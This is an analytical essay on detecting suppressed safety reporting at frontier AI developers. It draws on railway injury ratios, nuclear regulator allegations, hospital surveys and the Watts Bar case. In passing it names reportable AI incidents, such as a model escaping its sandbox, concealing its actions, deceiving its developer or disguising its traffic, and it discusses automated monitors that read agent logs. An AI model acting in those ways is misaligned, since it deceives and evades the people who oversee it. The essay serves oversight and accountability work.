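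In 2001 the Danish parliament passed a law that made incident reporting compulsory for aviation staff such as pilots and controllers. The law protected those who reported from penalties, required the system to keep their reports confidential, and made breaking that confidentiality an offence. *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, an article in the online aviation safety library SKYbrary, describes the law, drawing on an account by Peter Nørbjerg, head of incident investigation at the Danish air traffic control company Naviair.

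Denmark's law made at least three changes that might each increase reporting: the duty to report, the immunity and the secrecy. A rise in reports after 2001 could not show how much each change contributed. The law also required a new reporting system, so figures from before the law come from a different one. A comparison with the American episode would help only a little, because the FAA offered immunity and confidentiality without a duty to report, and the two countries differ in many other ways.

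Under the Danish scheme, a controller who made a mistake was safer reporting it than staying silent, but SB 53 gives a company no immunity for an incident it reports. Both aviation schemes removed a threat to the person who wrote the report, whereas the main legal threat at a frontier developer is to the employer. Aviation evidence can therefore help show whether frightened individuals speak up, but it is much less informative about whether a legal department edits what they wrote.

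The English study by Howell and colleagues compared hospital trusts with one another, so it cannot show how reporting changes when the law changes.

### European hotlines after the whistleblower directive

A more recent change in the law concerns company hotlines. According to U4, an anti-corruption research centre, the European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive requires public and private organisations with at least 50 staff to set up internal reporting channels. The directive also requires protection for people who use them. These requirements resemble the internal-channel part of SB 53 more than its duty to notify the state.

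NAVEX, which sells hotline software, publishes the median number of reports per 100 employees among its customers each year. Its figure for organisations based in Europe rose from 0.53 in 2022 to 0.63 in 2023, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. NAVEX suggested that the directive might explain the rise in EU countries. The one exception, according to the association's summary, was the United Kingdom, which is outside the EU and not subject to the directive. If British reports did stay level while those in the EU rose, that would be rough difference-in-differences evidence that the directive increased reporting.

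The next year's report, NAVEX (2025), showed a larger rise in the European median, from 0.49 in 2023 to 0.67 in 2024, an increase of 37 per cent. The previous edition put the 2023 median at 0.63, so the sample or the method must have changed between editions, and the two rises cannot be joined into one series.

The directive may also have changed who NAVEX's customers were. It obliged thousands of firms to open a reporting channel, which gave them a reason to buy one, and any new customers may differ from the old ones. The median could rise because the same firms received more reports or because different firms entered the sample. Tracking only firms that were customers in every year would separate these two effects.

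### More internal reports, fewer lawsuits

The largest study of the question found that companies that collected more internal reports tended to face less legal trouble. If the reports mainly supplied evidence for lawsuits, those companies should have faced more.

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, used a hotline provider's records to analyse nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 companies listed on American stock exchanges. They looked at how much information people gave, how thoroughly managers reviewed each report, how long the review took and how it ended. They also examined which firms used their systems more actively, judged partly by the number of reports received. Firms with more reports had fewer lawsuits and government fines, and the amounts involved were smaller.

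Stubben and Welch (2018) argue in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, a summary for lawyers, that a high number of reports is a sign that management is trying to get ahead of problems, not necessarily that the firm has more of them. This fits the hospital evidence, where better-led wards had more recorded errors. The explanation is also plausible because a manager who hears about harassment early can stop it before the victim sues.

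The evidence for causation is weaker than the word "impact" in the title implies, because neither a law nor random assignment determined which firms got more reports. NAVEX's *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies*, an article by the same researchers on the vendor's website, reports that firms with more active systems were also typically more profitable and had been in business longer. Such firms may have better managers and larger compliance departments, which would reduce lawsuits whether or not anyone used the hotline. Statistical controls can adjust for profit and age but not easily for good management. Lawsuits could also reduce reporting, if a firm already facing a large lawsuit tells its staff to stop putting complaints in writing. This legal filtering would produce the same correlation.

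The data also come from NAVEX, a company that benefits commercially from the finding that busy hotlines are associated with healthy firms, though that is no reason to reject the result. NAVEX's *The Value of Whistleblowing and Hotline Reporting* describes how the company gave the researchers limited access to its records. Every firm in the data had chosen to buy a reporting system, so the study provides no evidence about firms without one.

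The result may also transfer poorly to AI. The reports in the study concern matters such as theft, harassment and financial manipulation, where an early response can often settle the dispute. An engineer's note that a model disguised its traffic may stay damaging however well the company responds. The study gives a general counsel some reason to doubt that fewer written reports mean less legal risk, but it doesn't settle the question for the rare and very serious events that the reporting mandates cover.

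The researchers' talks with compliance officers are perhaps more useful for detection. Many executive teams had told them that their goal was zero reports. A company can reach that goal by not telling employees that its reporting channel exists. The article cites a 2014 survey by the law firm Freshfields Bruckhaus Deringer, in which nearly 30 per cent of managers said their company actively discouraged whistleblowing. A developer whose anonymous channel has received no reports after a year should have to show that its staff know about the channel.

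### Hotline benchmarks and the size of a developer

NAVEX's *2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2026) puts the median at a record 1.65 reports per 100 employees in 2025, nearly 5 per cent above the previous two years. It draws on 2.37 million reports from 4,052 organisations. *Whistleblowing* (2026), a commentary for corporate lawyers, calls the rise notable because in past periods of economic uncertainty people often reported less, for fear of drawing attention to themselves.

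Comparing a developer with that median is risky because the sample contains only organisations that received at least ten reports in the year (Morrison, 2026, *Benchmarking*). At the median rate, a company needs about 600 employees to receive ten reports. A company with 300 employees would expect five, and would enter the sample only if it received at least 3.3 reports per 100 employees, twice the median. Small developers would therefore appear to report less than the small firms in the benchmark even if their staff were equally willing to speak.

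The median also covers every kind of workplace complaint, so a developer could match it with reports about expenses and bullying and none about AI safety. Report volume also varies by region. NAVEX found that in 2024 organisations headquartered in North America received more than twice the volume of those in Europe or Asia Pacific.

It is not clear that any frontier developer has published a comparable figure. None of SB 53's duties to report incidents or share disclosures produces a public rate. A developer could nevertheless compile several series from records that it probably has:

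- **Flags per 100 staff.** The developer should count formal reports, tickets and chat messages separately, because they respond differently to a new law. It also has to decide whether contractors belong in the denominator. Dividing by staff removes the effect of hiring but not of automation, since the same hundred engineers may oversee many more agent runs than a year earlier.
- **Share of reports made anonymously.** Hotline provider Safecall found that 56 per cent of its cases were anonymous, according to Law Debenture's *The Safecall 2026 Whistleblowing Benchmark Report* (2026), so a majority of anonymous reports would not by itself be alarming. A rising share means more if the total is steady, because it then suggests that people who used to sign their reports have stopped.
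- **Time to closure.** NAVEX also found longer median closure times in 2025 and attributed them to more complex investigations. At a developer, a longer time could equally come from lawyers holding back a decision. Analysts should not calculate the median from closed cases alone, because a ticket that stays open forever would never count. The share of each quarter's flags still open after 60 days avoids this.

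Formal reports will be too few to reveal anything but a large change. A developer with 2,000 employees and the median reporting rate would receive about 33 a year. A fall to 25 could easily be due to chance (z is about 1), and even a halving would be only just detectable after a year. Tickets and chat messages are more numerous, so they are a better place to look for a change.

### The dates at which a change could appear

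Several legal dates could mark a break in a developer's series:

| Date | What changes | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Signatories commit to the EU Code of Practice | Companies joined by choice |
| January 2026 | California's SB 53 applies | The reporting duty and the anonymous channel begin together |
| August 2026 | Enforcement of the EU rules is due | It comes weeks after the Hugging Face attack |
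| January 2027 | The New York and Illinois laws begin | Two laws share one date |
| 2028 | Illinois adds framework and audit duties | Outside auditors may change what staff write down |

SB 53 is a poor test of the anonymous channel at a company that had no such channel before 2026, because there is no earlier volume to compare. Chat messages and tickets existed before then and could show whether people wrote less once the duty to report began. But some people may have moved to the new channel, so an analyst would have to add up the volumes from all the routes, then check separately whether the concerns in each still contain the same detail.

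January 2027 looks better in one respect, because the main change for a large Californian developer will be New York's 72-hour deadline. The developer will already have had its anonymous channel for a year, so the Illinois channel requirement should add little. But if the deadline leads people to leave facts unwritten, the number of tickets may hardly change. The useful measure is then the share of flags whose original text mentions a covered fact, such as a model escaping its sandbox or concealing its actions.

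However, the year before is an unreliable baseline. Companies were introducing their new channels in the first quarter of 2026, the July attack on Hugging Face probably affected flagging in the third, and lawyers are likely to brief staff on the New York and Illinois laws in the fourth. Only the second quarter has no obvious disturbance, and three months is far too short to measure a 25% fall in a series of 60 flags.

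Records from 2024 and 2025 would give a longer baseline, if developers still have them. By January 2027, a developer that routinely deletes its chat history after a year will have erased most of what its engineers wrote before California's law applied.

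## Ratios that reveal missing reports

A single count cannot separate events from reporting, but dividing it by a count of events that nobody could easily hide can help. A worker with a broken leg goes to hospital and the company finds out. A worker with a strained back can come in, sit at a desk for a week and never appear in the log. If people start keeping injuries quiet, the strained backs vanish and the broken legs stay, so the ratio between them falls. In terms of capture rates:

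> minor reports ÷ serious reports = (minor events × their capture rate) ÷ (serious events × their capture rate)

A falling ratio of minor to serious reports means that the capture rate for minor events has fallen, if two conditions hold. First, serious events are hard to hide, so their capture rate stays close to 1. Second, a busier year adds minor and serious events in the same proportion, so the growth cancels out. Most of the difficulty is in checking these conditions.

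### Injuries missing from the railway's books

Network Rail, which owns and maintains most of Britain's railway track, had to report two main kinds of worker injury to the Office of Rail Regulation under the rules of the time, known as RIDDOR. Major injuries were typically broken bones, amputations, dislocations or anything needing more than 24 hours in hospital. Lost-time injuries left someone unable to do their full normal duties for more than three days in a row. The company recorded milder injuries only internally.

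In April 2010 the regulator questioned the figures. Network Rail and its contractors were reporting about one lost-time injury for every major one, when five years earlier they had reported about three. After pressure from the Unite union, the company's chairman asked the Rail Safety and Standards Board, an industry body, to investigate. RSSB's *Independent review of RIDDOR reporting by Network Rail and its contractors* (2011) drew on 81 interviews, a confidential reporting line and the injury databases. It gives the number of lost-time injuries per major injury in the two parts of the business where reports had gone missing:

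| Year | Maintenance (mostly Network Rail staff) | Infrastructure Projects (mostly contractors) |
|---|---|---|
| 2005/06 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| 2006/07 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 2007/08 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| 2008/09 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 2009/10 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Mid to late 2010, after a new briefing | 2.9 | 2.5 |

Directors believed the accident rate had fallen because they had bought better gloves and banned Stanley knives for stripping cables. This is a reasonable argument. Gloves prevent cuts but not broken legs, so the ratio would fall even if nobody were hiding anything.

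Other figures in the review count against that explanation. If it were right, injuries too mild to report should have fallen as well, but they rose from about 14 to 18 per major injury over the same five years. The shortage was confined to injuries just above the legal reporting threshold. In the summer of 2010, Network Rail briefed its staff and contractors again on what the law required. Over the next six four-week periods, they recorded 801 minor injuries and classified 82 of them as reportable. In the same periods a year earlier, they had recorded 835 and classified 32 as reportable. A change that large would almost never occur by chance (z is about 5).

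RSSB took 3:1 as a reasonable ratio for this kind of work and estimated that 500 to 600 lost-time injuries had gone unreported over five years, or 37 to 42 per cent of the true total in those two parts of the business. Network Rail searched its records and found only 76. The company said that the old records contained too little information and that it could no longer follow up with the people involved. That is plausible, but the larger figure still depends on the choice of benchmark. British construction firms reported about 2:1, and mining and utility firms about 3.4:1. Network Rail's corrected totals for the whole company were 1,040 lost-time and 523 major injuries, which is also 2:1. By the construction benchmark, no injuries would be missing over the five years as a whole, although the later years would still fall short. Construction firms probably under-report too, which supports a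 higher benchmark. Still, the ratio's fall over time and its rebound after the briefing are much firmer evidence than the estimate of 500 to 600.

Even the count of major injuries, the ratio's denominator, was incomplete. Network Rail found 75 that its internal safety reports had left out, 14 per cent of the total, mostly less obvious cases such as dislocated joints. These omissions made the ratio look healthier than it was.

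The pressure not to report came from how managers used the figures. Network Rail judged itself and its contractors on an accident frequency rate, which counted reportable accidents per 100,000 hours worked and gave a lost-time injury the same weight as a death. In 2006 it suspended Carillion, a large contractor, from bidding for new work, and other contractors concluded that they would lose contracts if their rate was bad. Some had an unwritten policy of not reporting. Some injured workers were offered money to come back on light duties, which hid the lost time, although the law still required a report. Workers on zero-hours contracts, which guarantee no work, feared they would not be called again if they reported an accident.

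Network Rail's own maintenance teams earned certificates, fleeces and mugs for 365 days without a reportable accident, and from October 2007 the certificates also earned points in a league table. By 2009/10 an average unit lost 50 points for a lost-time injury, but 4,300 if it also lost its 365-day certificate. The Maintenance ratio began falling steadily in the year the league table started. The contractors had been under pressure for longer, and their ratio was already low.

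RSSB concluded that most of the under-reporting was deliberate, but it found no evidence that directors had ordered it and doubted that bonuses were an important cause. The regulator had noted the falling ratio in its papers in 2007/08 and 2008/09, but nobody asked for an explanation until 2010.

These pressures were more commercial than legal, but they depended on a legal category. Interviewees said a reportable injury was a big deal simply because it was reportable. A frontier developer that celebrated a year with no critical safety incidents would give its staff a similar motive to keep incidents out of that category.

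### States with few injuries and many deaths

Deaths are harder to hide than nonfatal injuries. Mendeloff and Burns (2013) compared the rates of both among construction workers across American states, using federal figures that start in 2003. States with low nonfatal injury rates tended to have high death rates, and vice versa, according to *States with Low Workplace Nonfatal Injury Rates Have High Fatality Rates* (2012), a summary from RAND, which published the work. At the extremes, according to the trade magazine EHS Today, Alabama, Arkansas, Georgia, Kentucky, Louisiana and Tennessee had few reported injuries and many deaths, while Arizona, California, Maine, Oregon, Washington and Wisconsin had many reported injuries and few deaths.

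The comparison is useful because the two rates come from different sources. According to CDC's *Measuring Workplace Risks across States*, the nonfatal rates rest on employers' own reports, while the deaths come from a federal census of fatal injuries. The analysis excludes deaths from road crashes, air crashes and violence to focus on those caused by construction hazards.

Under-reporting is a natural explanation. The states with few injuries and many deaths tended to be in the South, with lower wages, weaker unions and lower compensation for injured workers, so a hurt worker there had less to gain from a claim and less protection if he made one. But generous compensation can also encourage people to claim for injuries that others would work through, or to stay off work longer. The researchers thought compensation explained only part of the pattern. We can't tell from their data which states'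 injury counts are more accurate, but someone who ranked these states by reported injuries alone would have placed some of the most dangerous among the safest.

### Why there is no standard ratio

Studies of industrial accidents have found different ratios of minor to serious events, so they don't give one correct ratio to compare every company with. In the 1930s Herbert Heinrich, an American safety engineer, proposed that every major injury comes with 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Safety managers still draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. In 1969 Frank Bird analysed about 1.75 million industrial accidents and found 9.8 minor injuries, 30.2 cases of property damage and 600 incidents without loss for each serious injury. In 1975 Tye and Pearson counted three injuries with a short absence and 50 that needed first aid for each serious injury.

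For a workplace with 20 serious injuries, Heinrich's figure implies 580 minor ones and Bird's implies 196. The studies defined their categories differently, and their figures depend on what people had reported, so any under-reporting would have distorted them too.

A fixed ratio is also unlikely in principle, because each hazard has its own. Most cuts from stripping cable are minor, but many falls from a bridge are fatal. A company that moves workers from stripping cable to working on bridges will see its ratio fall even if everyone reports everything.

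A weaker version of the idea has better support. *Examining Factors That Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018) used records from more than 25,000 establishments. Its lead author, the government statistician Patrick Yorio, told the safety trade magazine ISHN that less severe events in a mine help predict a later death there. Minor and serious events are therefore connected within a site, even though the numbers vary between sites. This supports comparing a company with its own past, one type of hazard at a time, but it is a poor reason to expect a new AI developer to match a figure from another industry.

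### From 400:20 to 180:18

Imagine a developer that logs 400 near misses and 20 reportable incidents in the year before a reporting mandate, then 180 and 18 in the year after. The ratio halves from 20 to 10. (Real developers will have far fewer incidents that meet the state laws' definitions, so these figures are for illustration.)

The change is only just larger than chance would produce. For a Poisson count, the variance of its logarithm is roughly one divided by the count, so the change in the logarithm of the ratio has a standard error of

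> √(1/400 + 1/20 + 1/180 + 1/18) ≈ 0.34

The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69, which gives a z of about 2.1. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the counts of 20 and 18, so better records of near misses would hardly reduce it. If flags cluster enough to double the variance, z falls to about 1.5.

Under RSSB's method, the old ratio of 20 near misses per incident means 18 incidents should have come with 360, so an estimated 180 are missing. The 95 per cent range is wide, from about 6 to more than 500.

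Several different causes could move the ratio, and some leave it alone:

| What happened | Near misses | Reportable incidents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 400 | 20 | 20 |
| Safer systems cut everything by a tenth | 360 | 18 | 20 |
| The same, and staff stop recording half the near misses | 180 | 18 | 10 |
| Better tools prevent mainly the small failures | 180 | 18 | 10 |
| A wider legal definition turns 18 near misses into incidents | 382 | 38 | 10 |
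| Reviewers downgrade half the incidents to near misses | 410 | 10 | 41 |
| Staff stop recording half the near misses and reviewers downgrade half the incidents | 210 | 10 | 21 |

A change of definition that moves events across the legal threshold would leave the total at 420, so it cannot explain the fall to 198 in the example. The company might instead have stopped counting trivial sandbox errors as near misses, in which case they should appear in a lower category. An analyst needs at least three bands of severity to check this. At Network Rail, the third band, injuries too mild to report, ruled out the gloves as an explanation.

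Better tools are harder to distinguish from underreporting, because both produce a ratio of 180:18. To attribute the ratio to a tool, a reviewer has to identify the tool and the failures it prevents, then check that other kinds of near miss did not also fall. Another test is to repeat Network Rail's briefing on what to record. If reports of near misses recover within a few months, the near misses were happening but going unreported.

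The last row of the table is the most worrying for a regulator because the ratio has barely moved even though half the near misses went unrecorded and half the incidents were mislabeled. Downgrading incidents, whether deliberately or not, raises the ratio and can cancel the effect of unrecorded near misses, so the ratio is useful only alongside the two counts used to calculate it.

### Concerns that go to the regulator instead of the boss

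Staff who do not trust internal reporting may take their concerns outside the company, creating a count that the company does not control. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, accepts complaints directly from workers and calls them allegations. It pays special attention to allegations from people on site, because a large number may mean that workers are reluctant to raise concerns with their employer.

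NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024 compares each operating site's onsite allegations with the median across sites, which was three that year. A site with one reactor gets a closer look if its count exceeds 2.25 times the median. The threshold rises to 3 times the median for sites with two reactors and 4.5 times for sites with three, because larger workforces generate more complaints. Two plants exceeded their thresholds in 2024. Onsite allegations had risen from 4 to 20 at Saint Lucie in Florida and from 3 to 11 at Quad Cities in Illinois.

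At Saint Lucie, the agency's inspectors on a routine visit interviewed 12 people from engineering, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection, and concluded that staff felt free to raise concerns. They had not interviewed anyone from operations, where most complaints about a climate of fear came from. A separate team then interviewed about 75 people in operations and found that, because of how senior managers behaved, most operators would not take a nuclear safety concern up their chain of command. At Quad Cities, by contrast, inspectors interviewed 179 people and judged the climate adequate.

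The rule found one real problem out of two, which is acceptable for screening but far too weak to support a firm conclusion. The number of internal complaints might have distinguished the plants sooner. NRC compares trends in each plant's own programme for staff concerns with trends in the concerns the agency receives, but it describes the comparison in words and doesn't publish a ratio. At Quad Cities, the internal programme also received more nuclear safety concerns than the year before, so people were using both routes. At Saint Lucie, both the agency and the company received more concerns from operations, but complaints about retaliation rose sharply at the agency while the company's programme received none. The agency substantiated none of the retaliation complaints, so they are evidence of where staff chose to complain, not of whether retaliation took place. Two plants are too few to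 test the ratio, but they illustrate how it could work.

A later fall in outside complaints is also hard to interpret. In NRC statistics, allegations from all outside sources fell from 21 in 2024 to 3 in 2025 at Saint Lucie and from 11 to 3 at Quad Cities, although inspectors had confirmed a problem at only one of the plants.

Workforce size also matters more than the rule allows for. According to the NRC, allegations about the two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia fell from 38 in 2021 to 29, 9 and 5 over the next three years. The reactors started operating in 2022 and 2023, so the likely reason is that thousands of construction workers had left the site.

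### Near misses per incident at an AI developer

An AI developer could compute near misses per reportable incident from its own tickets, but its count of reportable incidents would be less reliable than the railway's. This is because an incident in which a model deceives its developer without harming anyone outside the company can go unreported as easily as a railway worker's strained back, even if it is legally the most serious kind. A developer with no reportable incidents in a year can't compute the ratio for that year.

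A better denominator would be events that leave a trace in some other system whether or not anyone reports them. Examples are emergency cancellations of passwords and access keys, halted training runs, and notices to outside companies whose systems an agent has touched. These are the closest equivalent to a broken leg. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed the July 2026 break-in before OpenAI said anything.

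Growth in agent activity cancels out of this ratio only if small and serious failures increase at the same rate. Agents that work longer with wider permissions probably cause proportionally more serious failures, which would lower the ratio even without filtering. Computing the ratio separately for runs of similar length and permissions would remove some of this effect.

### Staff flags against automated monitors

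Developers can also compare what staff flag with what automated monitors detect. These monitors are programs, often AI models, that read logs of agents' actions and raise an alert when something looks wrong. Their alerts don't depend on career concerns or legal advice, which can discourage staff from reporting.

The analyst should confirm each alert and then check whether a member of staff flagged the same event, because false alerts and events that only staff notice distort the simple ratio of flags to alerts. Suppose monitors find 200 real events in each of two quarters, and staff flagged 50 of them (25 per cent) in the first quarter and 30 (15 per cent) in the second. The z-score for that fall is 2.5. This is stronger evidence than the earlier fall from 60 flags to 45, because the analyst now knows how many events there were to flag. Matching the events also lets the analyst compare the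 wording of each flag with the log and find concerns that were toned down.

The same data give a rough estimate of how many events both staff and monitors missed. Ecologists estimate a fish population by marking a catch, releasing it and seeing how many fish in the next catch are marked. Similarly, if staff raised 80 events and 50 of them were among the 200 that monitors found, the estimated total is 80 × 200 / 50 = 320. Staff and monitors together found 230, so they missed about 90.

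The estimate assumes that staff and monitors find events independently, which they rarely do. Both are good at catching blatant misbehaviour, so their findings overlap more than they would if independent, and the estimated total comes out too low. Alerts can also discourage flags, since an engineer who sees one on the dashboard has little reason to write up the same event. One way to avoid this is to run a new monitor over old logs and check which of its discoveries staff had flagged at the time, since they could not have relied on alerts that did not yet exist.

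Agent activity distorts this measure more than any other. If runs grow fivefold, detections may rise from 200 to 1,000, but the engineers cannot read five times as many logs. They might flag 80 of those events instead of 50, and their share would fall from 25 per cent to 8 per cent even though nobody had become more afraid to report. The analyst should therefore use only runs that a person reviewed. The monitor must also stay the same, because a better version would detect more events and lower the share even if staff reported as before. The developer can run one version over both quarters' logs if it has kept them.

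### Outside disclosures per internal flag

For AI developers, the equivalent of the nuclear ratio is the number of disclosures to regulators, courts or the press divided by the number of concerns raised internally. A rising ratio suggests that people are giving up on internal reporting. Unlike a staff survey, the ratio is based on what people did rather than what they say they would do, but the counts will be very small. An increase from two outside disclosures a year to six could easily be chance (z = 1.4). The NRC can compare each plant with more than 50 others, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, so their median would be a poor benchmark.

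Once agents open tickets about their own errors, the number of internal flags in the denominator could multiply and the ratio would fall sharply, even if every worried engineer had gone to the Attorney General. The developer should therefore count only flags that a person wrote. Human flags may also rise with the number of runs, while outside disclosures probably depend more on the number of staff, so both are worth reporting per 100 employees next to the ratio.

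Publishing the result could also expose the people who raised concerns. The NRC's report leaves out allegation counts for most of the smaller firms the agency licenses, because a firm with few employees could work out who had complained. Members of a 20-person safety team at an AI developer would be just as easy to identify.

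## Speak-up surveys from hospitals and nuclear plants

Counts and ratios only cover concerns that left a trace. To learn about the others, someone has to ask the people who had them. Hospitals and nuclear plants have surveyed staff for decades, mainly to measure speak-up climate, the shared belief among staff about whether raising a concern is safe and useful. These surveys can identify places where people keep quiet, but they cover much less of what happens after someone raises a concern. An AI developer would need to add questions about that to find legal filtering.

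### Two hospital questionnaires

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) released a hospital survey in 2004 and a revised version in 2019. The revised version has 40 items, according to AHRQ. Thirty-two of them form ten composite measures, each on one theme. Two stand alone, and six cover the respondent's background.

Under "communication openness", staff rate how often people in their unit speak up when they see something that may harm a patient, and how often they do so when the person at fault has more authority. Under "response to error", they say whether the unit holds mistakes against people and whether it tries to learn from errors or assign blame. One stand-alone item records how many safety events the respondent has reported in the past 12 months, from none to 11 or more.

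AHRQ's *2021 SOPS Hospital 2.0 Database Report* (2021) scores each item as the percentage of respondents who gave a favourable answer. For a negative statement, such as one about staff being afraid to ask questions, disagreeing is favourable. A composite score is the average of its items, so four items at 70, 66, 62 and 58 per cent give 64. The report calculates the number of reported events separately, which is sensible because more reports need not mean a worse ward.

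The latest edition of AHRQ's *SOPS Hospital Database*, from 2024, covers more than 280,000 staff at 445 hospitals. The hospitals volunteered, so they do not represent all American hospitals. AONL's *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores*, a summary from an association of nursing leaders, reports a score of 64 per cent for response to error. It also reports that 80 per cent of respondents said their supervisors considered staff suggestions, addressed safety concerns and did not encourage shortcuts. Many people evidently trust their manager to listen but still expect trouble over a mistake. AHRQ invited hospitals to send in new data in June 2026, according to HASC's *June 1 to 19 Share Your SOPS Hospital Survey Results* (2026), so new figures may appear soon.

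Each hospital gets a report that compares its scores with the database. In an example from AHRQ, a hospital scored 63 per cent on response to error, against 64 for the database, and 51 per cent on staffing, against 58. The average hospital in the 2024 edition had about 640 respondents, for a margin of error of roughly 4 points. By that standard the 1-point gap is noise and the 7-point gap is probably real. An AI developer with 100 respondents would have a margin of about 9 points and could miss gaps of either size.

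The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire, the other widely used instrument, was developed from a survey of airline cockpit crews. Sexton and colleagues (2006) tested it on 10,843 staff in 203 clinical areas. It covers teamwork, safety climate, job satisfaction, stress, management and working conditions. Respondents say, for example, whether it is difficult to speak up about a problem with patient care, and whether they would feel safe as patients in their own unit. Analysts convert the five possible answers to 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, average each person's scores by theme, and usually count an average of at least 75 as positive.

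The item about being a patient avoids the awkwardness of criticising colleagues. An equivalent item for engineers might be whether they would trust the company's incident tickets to give an outsider an accurate account of what happened last month.

### How nuclear inspectors question staff

The NRC expects each plant to maintain a "safety conscious work environment". The NRC's *Safety Culture/Safety-Conscious Work Environment Issue of Concern Followup* (2021), a procedure for inspectors, defines this as one where the company encourages employees to raise safety concerns and they can do so, with their managers or the NRC, without fear of retaliation. The company must also review concerns promptly, prioritize and resolve them properly, and tell the person who raised them what happened. In a "chilled" environment, employees perceive that someone is suppressing or discouraging concerns.

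This definition covers more than whether people feel safe speaking up, because it includes how an organization handles a concern after somebody raises it. A plant where everyone speaks freely but nothing gets fixed would not meet the definition.

When the NRC suspects a problem, its inspectors start by reviewing about 18 months of repair records, complaints to the agency and concerns raised inside the company. They then hold focus groups of 8 to 12 people from the same work group. The inspectors choose the participants at random from the organisation chart, so managers cannot pick who attends. They aim to hear from 10 to 20 per cent of each work group, and they meet supervisors separately.

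The sample questions concern specific events. Inspectors ask whether people know of anyone who filed a report and got a negative response, or of any statement or action that could discourage a colleague from identifying a safety concern. They also ask what has changed in the past 18 months that might have put people off raising concerns. Someone can describe what happened to a colleague without admitting to being frightened themselves. Under separate NRC guidance, assessors ask about norms, the unwritten rules people follow, which may differ from official policy. They check the answers against written records, observed behaviour and case studies. Legal filtering is most likely to be an unwritten rule, since few companies would put it in a policy.

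The NRC's (2023) procedure for routine inspections also includes confirming that a safety conscious work environment exists. On 25 March 2026 the agency's commissioners voted for changes that, with earlier ones, cut its baseline inspection hours by 38 per cent (NRC, *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*). The relevant team inspection will take place every three years instead of every two, with two inspectors instead of four, and will concentrate on how plants correct problems (Morgan Lewis, *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*, 2026). It is unclear how much interviewing about climate will continue.

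The NRC went much further at Millstone, a Connecticut plant whose three reactors were all shut down by the spring of 1996 amid safety problems and complaints of retaliation. In October 1996 it ordered the owner, Northeast Utilities, to hire an independent party to oversee its handling of employees' safety concerns. Little Harbor Consultants took the job, and the order lasted until 1999. An overseer who stays that long can question staff before and after a reform and follow individual concerns from start to finish, which a team visiting for a week cannot do. But the company needed the NRC's approval to restart its reactors, so managers and staff whose jobs were at stake had a reason to describe the climate as improving.

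### Watts Bar, 2009 to 2017

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company owned by the US government, runs the Watts Bar nuclear plant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began a review in late 2015 after receiving complaints. In March 2016 it told TVA, in *Chilled Work Environment for Raising and Addressing Safety Concerns*, that staff in the plant's operations department did not feel free to raise safety concerns because they feared retaliation.

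TVA's own surveys had shown similar problems for years. TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Request for Final Action* (2017) includes a history that NTD, a firm of nuclear consultants, compiled from more than 400 interviews and many internal documents. Surveys by a specialist firm, Synergy, found mistrust and some intimidation in 2009 and 2011. In Synergy's 2013 survey, Watts Bar was in the bottom tenth of the industry for its safety conscious work environment, and its scores had fallen since 2009. Staff wrote 1,203 comments, 82 per cent of them negative. Only 52 were directly about the climate for raising concerns, including 14 about retaliation and 11 about fear of it.

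In 2015 TVA switched to a survey firm with no experience of the nuclear industry and no earlier TVA data for comparison. TVA then cited the new survey as evidence of improvement. NTD could not find out why TVA had switched firms, and did not think the results supported the claim. Even in the new survey, Watts Bar did noticeably worse than TVA's other two plants. Changing survey firms disrupts comparisons over time, just as changing the severity scale does for flags, so an AI developer should keep the same core questions whoever runs the survey.

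The Watts Bar records also contain something close to legal filtering. A member of a team that investigated the plant's fire protection in October 2015 told the inspector general's staff that three senior leaders had resisted naming safety culture as the cause. He said they worried that the plant's second reactor would not get its licence. This is one person's account, but NTD also concluded that managers had improperly influenced the findings of several internal investigations.

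In its *Response to NRC Letter Concerning a Chilled Work Environment* (2016), TVA repeatedly described its own findings as a "degraded work environment". Unlike "chilled", "degraded" has no regulatory meaning. NTD thought TVA's wording had helped give the NRC an inaccurate picture, and another consultant, hired by TVA itself, also advised it to drop the term. TVA managers replied that they had acknowledged a chilled environment and their part in creating it. In the 2016 response, TVA also promised to search its earlier surveys for warnings it had missed.

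In September 2016 the NRC returned and spoke to 136 people in 17 focus groups and 22 interviews. Its *Watts Bar Nuclear Plant* (2016) reports that nearly all said they would personally raise a nuclear safety concern, but nearly half thought retaliation was possible. A survey with only the question about raising concerns would have given the plant an excellent score.

The inspectors also found that staff had a very narrow idea of "nuclear safety". Many said they would not raise other kinds of concern, such as faulty procedures or work orders closed before the work was finished, even though these could easily affect nuclear safety. Staff at an AI developer may likewise say they would always report a "critical safety incident" while keeping quiet about an odd log entry that might turn out to be one. Survey questions should therefore describe events in ordinary words rather than statutory terms.

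Anonymous surveys at Watts Bar had also become less useful. Staff confused the short surveys from the company's employee concerns programme with others that required their work unit, length of service, age range and gender, so they did not believe any were anonymous. Most could not remember hearing the results. Some workers the company approached for interviews in 2016 refused to talk, and one turned his badge round so that nobody could identify him as having refused. These refusals were some of the clearest evidence at the plant, and an analyst who treated them as missing data would have lost it.

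The NRC and TVA went to mediation in June 2017, and TVA agreed to a long list of corrective actions under a formal order. They were still holding public meetings about progress in October 2018, according to the Southeast Compact Commission's *Public Meeting Held re Safety Concerns at Watts Bar Nuclear Power Plant*.

### Do low scores go with missing reports?

The 2013 survey seems to have given early warning of the problems at Watts Bar, but some plant always scores in the bottom tenth. An analyst would need the results for plants where no problems came to light to know how often a low score is a false alarm.

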